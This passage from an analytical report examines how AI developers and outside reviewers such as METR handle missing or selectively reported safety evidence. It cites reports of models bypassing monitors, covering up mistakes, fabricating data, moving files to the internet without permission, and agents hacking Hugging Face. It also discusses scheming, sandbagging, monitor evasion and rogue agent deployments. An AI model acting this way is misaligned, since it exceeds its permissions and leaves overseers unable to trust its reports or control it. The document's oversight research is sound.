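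New votes would not have corrected this error, because the voters were judging a model that the public did not have. The original score may have been accurate for that model. If a developer made the same substitution in a safety case, readers would have no leaderboard where they could notice the difference.

Outsiders have also filled gaps in tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 things a developer should report about such tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to three of the most detailed reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

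The o3 report included a virology test made by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used an easier format, where the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement. But OpenAI had stated which format it used, SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had scores from the harder format and withheld them.

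Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model, which took an easier format than the experts did. Even so, readers of the original report could see that Gemini was improving but not that it had roughly reached expert level.

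Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its report, or without one. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card on 16 April. The version that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google had said that it held back the card because the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

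A late report gives the results but may not show whether the company had them when it released the model. The company may have kept finished results from the public for a few weeks, or it may have released the model before knowing what the tests would show, which is arguably worse. STREAM partly addresses this by asking developers how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release.

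### Gaps of unknown cause

Most missing information falls into this group. The largest regular survey is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities, who score AI companies on whether they disclose 100 specific things about their data, models and products. In the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100, but companies varied enormously:

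| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was about a third lower than in 2024, when it was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the researchers changed the criteria for the first time in 2025, the year Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. They also assessed some companies for the first time and had to search for information about six that did not prepare their own reports. Changes in particular disclosures are firmer evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

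Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish results from tests of capabilities and risks but say too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the skill being tested. A company that measured the overlap and withheld an unfavorable result would get the same mark in their index as one that never measured it.

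Reed and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked more closely at individual tests. Two analysts checked most tests independently, and the group then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. Counting partly met criteria, the most fully described test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Of the 23 criteria applied across the three reports, 16 were met by at least one report, so companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's reporting practices.

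None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. Without the elicitation details, a reader cannot check whether a company tried several prompts and reported the weakest result. The companies may have left these details out to save space, protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers, and Reed and colleagues do not claim to know which.

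Information is scarcer still for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human involvement. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used agents. They found none for 135 of 240 safety entries (56%). They found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model it runs on, for only four agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded in some form. They searched only public documents and did not test the agents, so an empty entry may mean that a company did the work but did not publish it.

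Developers also use powerful models internally, sometimes before the public knows about them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that no standard procedure exists for reporting on these models. They suggest that developers disclose, for example, how long the models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A developer could leave out all of this without departing from any accepted format, and outsiders would have nothing to compare its account with.

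The same uncertainty surrounds internal incidents. According to Mother Jones, Axios reported in late September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. The companies had published few of the results, and the sources knew of no tangible harm. OpenAI had disclosed six incidents that month in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. It then disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it did not consider these interactions a breach.

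The tens of thousands of incidents cover two companies, and Mother Jones describes the behaviour as something the companies provoke deliberately in safety tests, so the figure can't be treated as the total from which OpenAI disclosed six. Many could be repetitions of one harmless trick, or a few could be far more serious than anything OpenAI has published. Without a list, or at least a count by type and severity, outsiders can't tell whether the six are typical.

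### Why these cases give no rate

Outsiders can't count the results that a company successfully hides. Suppose companies in one industry omit ten important results and outsiders discover half of them, while companies in another omit 500 and outsiders discover one in a hundred. Both industries would have five documented omissions. Collecting more public documents doesn't solve this, because they contain only what someone has already published.

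The known cases were also discovered in unusual ways. Singh and colleagues could study Chatbot Arena because its contests were open to anyone, Zhu could compare old and new policies because archives had kept the old ones, and SecureBio could rerun its own test. The public learned about the NIST study from people who talked about it, and about the doubts of OpenAI's GPT-4o testers because the company admitted its mistake. Outsiders cannot use any of these methods to check for a hacking run recorded only on the developer's own servers. Outside reviewers such as METR have found omissions, but they had access that the public lacks.

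Faults are also easier to find when companies publish more. Reed and colleagues chose their three reports because they were among the most detailed available, and found something missing from each. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, so the comparison could not include them.

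## How outside reviewers check for missing evidence

Outside reviewers who see only a company's published documents can show that the documents give no evidence for a claim, but they can't tell whether the company has unpublished evidence for it. Reviewers with access to private documents can ask for that evidence, although they may still have to trust the company's answer.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

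In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. Its top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). They argue that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness to cause such harm, and test results suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. RobotCorp, the fictional company with 18 defeaters, borrowed this argument.

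*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how six people reviewed the safety case. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months altogether. They used a method called Assurance 2.0 and, as Leveson recommends, set out to show that the system was unsafe. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield co-invented Assurance 2.0, so the team's good opinion of the method isn't independent evidence that it works.

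Each reviewer first read the paper alone and noted concerns, so the group was less likely to settle on whatever one person had noticed. The team then made its own list of ways an internal model could cause severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed every defeater they could find and criticised each other's lists. The team also weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases.

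A separate list of hazards can help outsiders notice when an argument leaves one out. For example, Google DeepMind's top claim is broad enough to cover harm from ordinary mistakes or from a person misusing a model that is also scheming, but the reviewers could not tell whether the company meant to include either.

The reviewers could not tell how much harm counted as "severe", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The "model" could have meant the language model alone or the model with tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a real deployment decision,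 which is harsh if it was only research.

Some of the evidence named in the paper was missing. Google DeepMind claims that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and gives "threat modelling and examples" as support. The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. Anyone with the paper can make this check by looking for each piece of evidence it names.

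The reviewers then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents, so nobody had a motive to hide. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change can get past ordinary controls and cause severe harm, which weakens the argument that a harmful model would need expert stealth.

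The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on these tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also tried to calculate how much each result should change their confidence. This made them consider the evidence from several angles, but they could not use the numbers directly because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

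In other industries, a safety case draws on several engineering documents that identify the hazards, estimate the risks, set safety requirements and analyse what could still fail once the safeguards are in place. The reviewers saw none of these, and Google DeepMind had not published them with its paper. The company may have kept them private, or it may never have written them. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material before spending months on the rest.

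They recommend that a developer with confidential evidence should state that it exists, explain what part it plays in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A hidden test result would still escape a review like this one. Google DeepMind released its tests publicly, so an outsider can rerun them, but nobody can learn from the paper whether the company also tried prompts that it did not report. (Nothing suggests that it did.)

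### What Anthropic gave METR

METR started its official review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on 20 August 2025 and finished in late October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and the version with the planned redactions. The team also received the internal reviewers' draft, their unpublished assessment of Opus 4's autonomy, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

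Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. Such conversations can reveal early results that a company left out of its own report, because the company has less control over what outside testers know.

For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR separately assessed whether the company had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. A reviewer can therefore agree with a claim without approving the argument for it. This also helps catch missing evidence, because even a reviewer who agrees with the claim has to say whether the company provided enough information to support it.

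### The assurance checklist

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR expected to rely on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer.

METR first tried the checklist with OpenAI, for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers raised METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. But METR had to leave the checklist's exact wording out of its public GPT-5 report, as Lucas Sato of METR explained in an online comment. Readers therefore could not judge how much OpenAI had committed to. In the Anthropic review, METR printed the full checklist but not the answers.

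The checklist has ten items, several with explanations or sub-points. These extracts give the flavour:

- "The CoT was not directly optimized to be legible, understandable, or approved by humans." (The CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.)
- "The API available to METR permits access to raw (not summarized) reasoning traces".
- "There is no other information known about the model that researchers would consider essential" for judging the upper limit of its dangerous autonomous abilities.

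Other items cover whether the developer trained the model to hide an ability, and whether any version of the model, including early ones, had deliberately done badly on a test. One covers whether METR's access and information were good enough for it to roughly match the best performance the developer had seen internally.

Suppose the company with ten hacking runs had given a reviewer the model but not mentioned the tenth combination of prompts and tools. The company could leave that run out of its safety case without writing anything false. But to answer the last item on the checklist, it would have to tell the reviewer about the combination, admit that it could not confirm the item, or give a false answer in writing.

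The request for any other essential information is close to asking the company to state, "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom's buyer could check that statement, but METR cannot check it as easily. Several items also cover only what the company knows or what someone has observed, so an employee who had never heard of the tenth run could confirm them in good faith.

METR tried to make up for this in two ways. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object, and it asked to interview employees who had not yet read them. It works better to hold the interviews first, because once the whole company can see the official answers, it is harder to find someone they haven't influenced.

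The checklist has remained in use since the pilot. For a June 2026 evaluation, the material OpenAI provided included "updated answers to key claims" from a similar questionnaire, which METR had developed for a trial of a different kind of risk report (METR, 2026).

### One interview

Anthropic openly asked on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew about the relevant subjects. METR could privately contact these volunteers and other employees to arrange one-on-one interviews. By the time METR published the review, it had interviewed one person, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's answers.

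This is weak evidence, even if the employee was entirely candid. Suppose one of the answers was false and a fifth of the relevant staff knew it. An interview with one of them chosen at random would miss the problem 80% of the time. Ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time, since

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

That assumes everyone who knows will say so when asked. Volunteers are also not a random sample. Unhappy employees might be especially keen to come forward, or reluctant to answer a call on their employer's messaging system, so it isn't obvious which way the sample is biased.

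Asking employees can be a useful check. An employee can describe a test that appears in none of the documents METR has received, and people who give their accounts separately will find it hard to keep a false story consistent. But METR heard from too few employees to get much of this benefit.

### The answer that changed

After reading the full report and the checklist answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects: whether anyone had blown the whistle, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, and how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

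The most important correction of the review came from the question about training pressure. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so people and monitoring software would see signs of bad intentions in what it wrote. But if training rewards a model for writing reasoning that looks acceptable, such reasoning is weaker evidence of good intentions, which makes training pressure an undermining defeater.

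Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report as a result. In the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5, Anthropic later described how it had dealt with such pressures on Opus 4 and two later models.

The first answer seems to have come from people who had not looked closely enough, and METR does not suggest that anyone lied. A company that only had to fill in a form would have left the answer uncorrected. METR exposed the error with a follow-up question, which it thought to ask because the argument depended so heavily on the answer. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether similar questions would have exposed errors in the nine other items.

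Computing power was harder to check. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models that had caused no catastrophe. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. It later explained how it had estimated those improvements, and compared Opus 4's final score on a coding test with forecasts from early in one stage of training. METR could check whether the explanation made sense, but it could not directly verify the figures.

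METR's list of issues shrank by about half during the review, leaving three significant ones. One stemmed from training pressure, though METR said this had been reduced to a "limited extent". Another was that Anthropic had not explained how it determined the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or tamper with training data. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers, because "we found no concerning incidents" is more convincing if the company has kept track of them.

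### Testing the redactions

A reviewer who has both versions of a report can compare them and tell the public whether the company cut anything important. METR used the same four tests for redactions in 2025 and in its METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6:

| Test | Question | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
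| Scope | What did the company remove, and did it mark the place? | Small technical details, all marked | Five passages, each with a footnote |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons sound? | Yes: preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets | Broadly, though METR would have worded one label differently |
| Balance | Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
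| Materiality | Did the removed text affect the reviewer's assessment or disagreements? | Some of it did, on computing power and on differences between models | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Materiality is the most useful of the four for a reader worried about selective reporting, because a company could cut a single sentence, mark the cut and give a true reason for it, even if that sentence would defeat the argument. In 2025, METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the compute estimates but suggested that it summarise what they were for. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate, and added some detail about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

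These tests apply only to text that Anthropic wrote into the draft and then removed, not to facts that never reached the draft. In the March 2026 review, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, and some contained information that was not in Anthropic's report. METR states that it did not review whether the report should have included each item.

At least one omission concerned an error in published results. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on this test had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at it than reported. The published figure made the model look more dangerous than it was, so Anthropic had nothing to gain by leaving out the correction. METR became slightly less worried about this skill, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments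 in the report had undetected problems.

In another case, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR first called the lack of information about the scan a significant issue. Anthropic then told METR, among other details, that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of whether those tasks looked worse than the rest. After that, METR downgraded the issue to minor.

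METR published both examples and labelled other issues "resolved by private correspondence", so readers can at least see where unpublished information changed its mind. It also published two reviews, one for each draft it had received. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later draft (METR, 2026). Between the two reviews, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that Anthropic had already partly settled in private. Readers can compare the reviews to see which criticisms Anthropic answered by changing its text.

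### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to decide that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Most of its tests for this were no longer useful because the models did too well on them. In its sabotage report, the company wrote that none of the 16 participants believed better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

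METR compared this with the system card for the same model and found that five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three had thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two had thought it was already possible. The "0 of 16" was the count after Anthropic had gone back to those five. METR called Anthropic's wording somewhat overstated and warned that the follow-up might have pressured the five to change their minds.

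Finding this omission took no inside access because Anthropic had published the original answers in another document. But someone who read only the sabotage report would have seen a unanimous result and had no reason to look further. When a company leaves evidence out of one document and discloses it in another, most readers can end up as badly informed as if it had disclosed nothing.

METR looked at the survey again in May, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This time Anthropic gave it the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR learned that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic explained that it had counted that person as a no because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR had written in March that all five had changed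 their answers, so the company's summary had misled METR too.

| Source | What a reader learns about the 16 employees |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report | None thought the model could become a replacement within three months |
| The Opus 4.6 system card | Five first answered that it was likely or already possible, and Anthropic followed up with them |
| METR's review in May | One never directly answered; the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up |

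Anthropic followed up with only five of the 16 respondents, which has the same fault as searching for software bugs only in the alarming runs. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. That may be true, but some of the other eleven may also have misunderstood the question, by imagining a harder threshold. Following up with all 16 in the same way could have corrected mistakes in both directions.

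METR found no reason to think that the conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only Anthropic's summaries of them. An outsider needs to know what was said in those conversations, just as they would need to know what was said before the analyst changed "serious help" to "limited help".

The questionnaire had other faults that a reader of the published result could not have seen. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's opening lines that it would use the survey to help rule the threshold in or out. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could have nudged people towards the expected answer. The question also asked about "modest"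 improvements to scaffolding and tools, but Anthropic dropped the word "modest" when it reported the result, so readers would think the employees had ruled out more than they had.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a space to enter any percentage. It also doubted that staff could estimate such things well, because its earlier experiments had found that software developers misjudged how much AI affected their work.

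### Agreeing with a conclusion the evidence does not support

METR concluded in May that the evidence in Anthropic's report was "inadequate to establish" that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report.

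METR's agreement with Anthropic is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but it does not support the method Anthropic used to reach its decision. METR also acknowledged in March that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use to look back on. A company deciding whether to release a new model has no record of public use, and if the model turns out to be dangerous, that record will come too late to help.

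METR again wrote two reviews. One covered the report as it stood on 27 April. The other assumed that Anthropic would correct the count of survey answers and restore the word "modest", and so left out one significant and one minor issue. METR advised people to read the first, which includes the criticism of what Anthropic had published.

thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report. Readers of that report had no METR review from which to learn what the survey questions were or whether an answer had changed.

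### Starting from the company's data

In each of these reviews, METR began with an argument that Anthropic had already written. Later in 2026, it instead made its own estimate of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR used about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also disclosed that its team had been uncertain and had disagreed about some of this, which is more than most companies reveal about their safety assessments.

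A reviewer who starts from the data is more likely to notice a result that the company would have left out of its argument. The material Anthropic gave METR included benchmark scores for unreleased models, as ETV Bharat reported, and outsiders would not otherwise have known that those scores existed. But Anthropic still supplied the data, so METR could examine only what it received or knew to ask for.

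METR now wants developers to let it do more of this work. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents and to check whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. Asking about the second issue led to a correction to Anthropic's report in 2025, and the proposal would make that check routine. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, and it needs their cooperation to see private information.

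The study of Anthropic's research also shows how much the materiality test can matter. In the 2025 review, the redactions that mattered concerned a few points about computing power and differences between models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that in the newer study, "Some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted." Readers of the public version have to trust METR on those findings, much as METR had to trust Anthropic's compute figures the year before.

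## Who decides what a reviewer may publish

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a redaction summary, which explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers this because it had secured the right to do so before starting the study. Without that right, it would have had to publish the same conclusions without explaining why the evidence for them looked so thin.

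So a company can select evidence even after an outsider has done a sound review. Suppose a reviewer finds the tenth hacking run, judges it realistic and writes that the model gives attackers serious help. The public learns about the run only if the reviewer's contract allows it. Contracts can give the company five different powers:

| Power | What the company can do | If a favourable report appears | If no report appears |
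|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Point out errors in a draft, leaving the reviewer to decide | The conclusions are the reviewer's own | The company did not block it |
| Redacting secrets | Remove particular confidential details | The conclusions are the reviewer's own, but some evidence may be missing | The company did not block it |
| Approving the text | Withhold consent until it accepts the wording | The company may have negotiated the wording | The two sides may have failed to agree |
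| Vetoing publication | Stop the whole report | The company was willing to let people read it | The company may have stopped it |
| Leaving without notice | Withdraw partway through, with no public record that it took part | The companies that stayed could live with the findings | Readers learn nothing, because they do not know there was a review |

A company can influence a report without any formal right to approve it. Correcting facts is usually harmless, but even honest corrections tend to soften a report, because a company will search a draft harder for errors that make it look bad than for errors that flatter it. Comments on tone can soften it further. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback,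 and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two nonprofits stood by their findings, but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their drafting and editing.

### Vetoes

Anthropic had a general veto over the publication of METR's March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, as well as a right to redact it. METR disclosed this in an appendix and said Anthropic had the veto because the two were still trying out the process. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

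A company's veto does little to weaken the evidence from a favourable review. Suppose again that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A reviewer will write a critical report 80% of the time if the model is dangerous, and 10% of the time if it is safe. A favourable report then lowers the reader's estimate to 2.4%. If the company vetoes every critical report, the figure is still 2.4%, because the reviewer would have written the same favourable report without the veto. If the company could instead rewrite any report until it was favourable, the reader would learn nothing from it and should stay at 10%.

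The veto matters more when readers don't know how many reviews there were. A company could secretly commission three independent reviews, veto the critical ones and publish a favourable one. The chance that a dangerous model gets at least one favourable review is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The reader should therefore put the probability of danger at 5.1%, about twice the figure for a single review.

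A missing report, like silence about a test, is informative only if people expected a report. If readers know that a review took place and that the company vetoes every critical report and nothing else, a missing report raises the probability of danger to 47%. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, which would have made it hard to veto METR's review without people noticing.

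A company with a veto can also use it to bargain, offering to approve a report if the reviewer changes a paragraph. METR addressed this by disclosing the change it had made. It had reworded its description of one minor issue, which revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training, and it said none of its major conclusions depended on the missing details.

### Leaving without notice

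In February and March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about the industry.

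According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, no company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. But any company could have withdrawn silently, even after reading its private report, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its non-public information.

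This resembles publication bias in medicine. If researchers run ten trials of a drug and journals print only the four that went well, a doctor who reads all the published trials will overrate the drug, even though each trial was honest. Similarly, if companies with alarming private reports tend to leave, the public report will cover a safer group than the whole industry. Nothing in METR's account suggests that a fifth company took part and left, but readers would have had no way of knowing if one had.

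The findings are some evidence against heavy selection. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. Four companies stayed in the review despite that conclusion. They may have been more willing to stay because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so none had to worry about coming last.

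The report also includes a redaction summary statement, in which METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers can therefore treat the conclusions as resting mostly on the published evidence, and METR could have qualified the statement if a company had cut something that mattered. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges removing interesting details that supported its main claims without mentioning each removal. The statement also covers only redactions by the participating companies, so readers could not learn from it that a company had left.

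METR explained that it offered the silent exit partly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. The same concern made it slower to dispute redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. In return, it got more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier work, when some companies had required it to submit reports for approval. That was probably a good trade for a first attempt, since stricter terms might have attracted fewer companies. METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure standards next time.

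### Sixty-one pages and a summary

The terms for reviewers did not improve steadily. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. According to CNA, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and lent them devices that never left the premises.

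OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and unlike in some earlier reviews, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions.

The full report should stay private for a good reason: a detailed account of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. But that doesn't explain why the reviewers couldn't say whether OpenAI had redacted the summary. Readers can assume that METR and Redwood were willing to publish the summary, but they can't conclude that OpenAI removed nothing just because it mentions no redactions. The reviewers did disclose the restriction and said they expected more transparency in future.

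### The dispute over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators have wanted this because short tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. But embedded evaluators also see more information that the company may want to keep private.

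In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". The same month, evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions, which included independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton.

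In private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

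Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply rules out what the sources described, because Anthropic denied only that it was true of all its discussions and OpenAI described only its standard practice. The monitoring review that summer had not followed that practice, since METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions.

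### What Anthropic agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among what Anthropic may redact.

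Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

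A company can reasonably extend access gradually, but this arrangement gives a new evaluator a reason to please the company while the company controls the text of the evaluator's reviews. A favourable review from an evaluator in the lowest tier should therefore count for less than the same review from METR, even if the evaluator was candid.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour and evaluations) and Goodfire (which analyses the internal workings of models). Their terms differ considerably.

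Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It is sending six people for four months and will write two reports. According to its announcement, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency".

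Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If an engineer told Apollo about a tenth hacking run, Apollo would have to find the log or ask OpenAI to confirm the run. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not describe the run, but it could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

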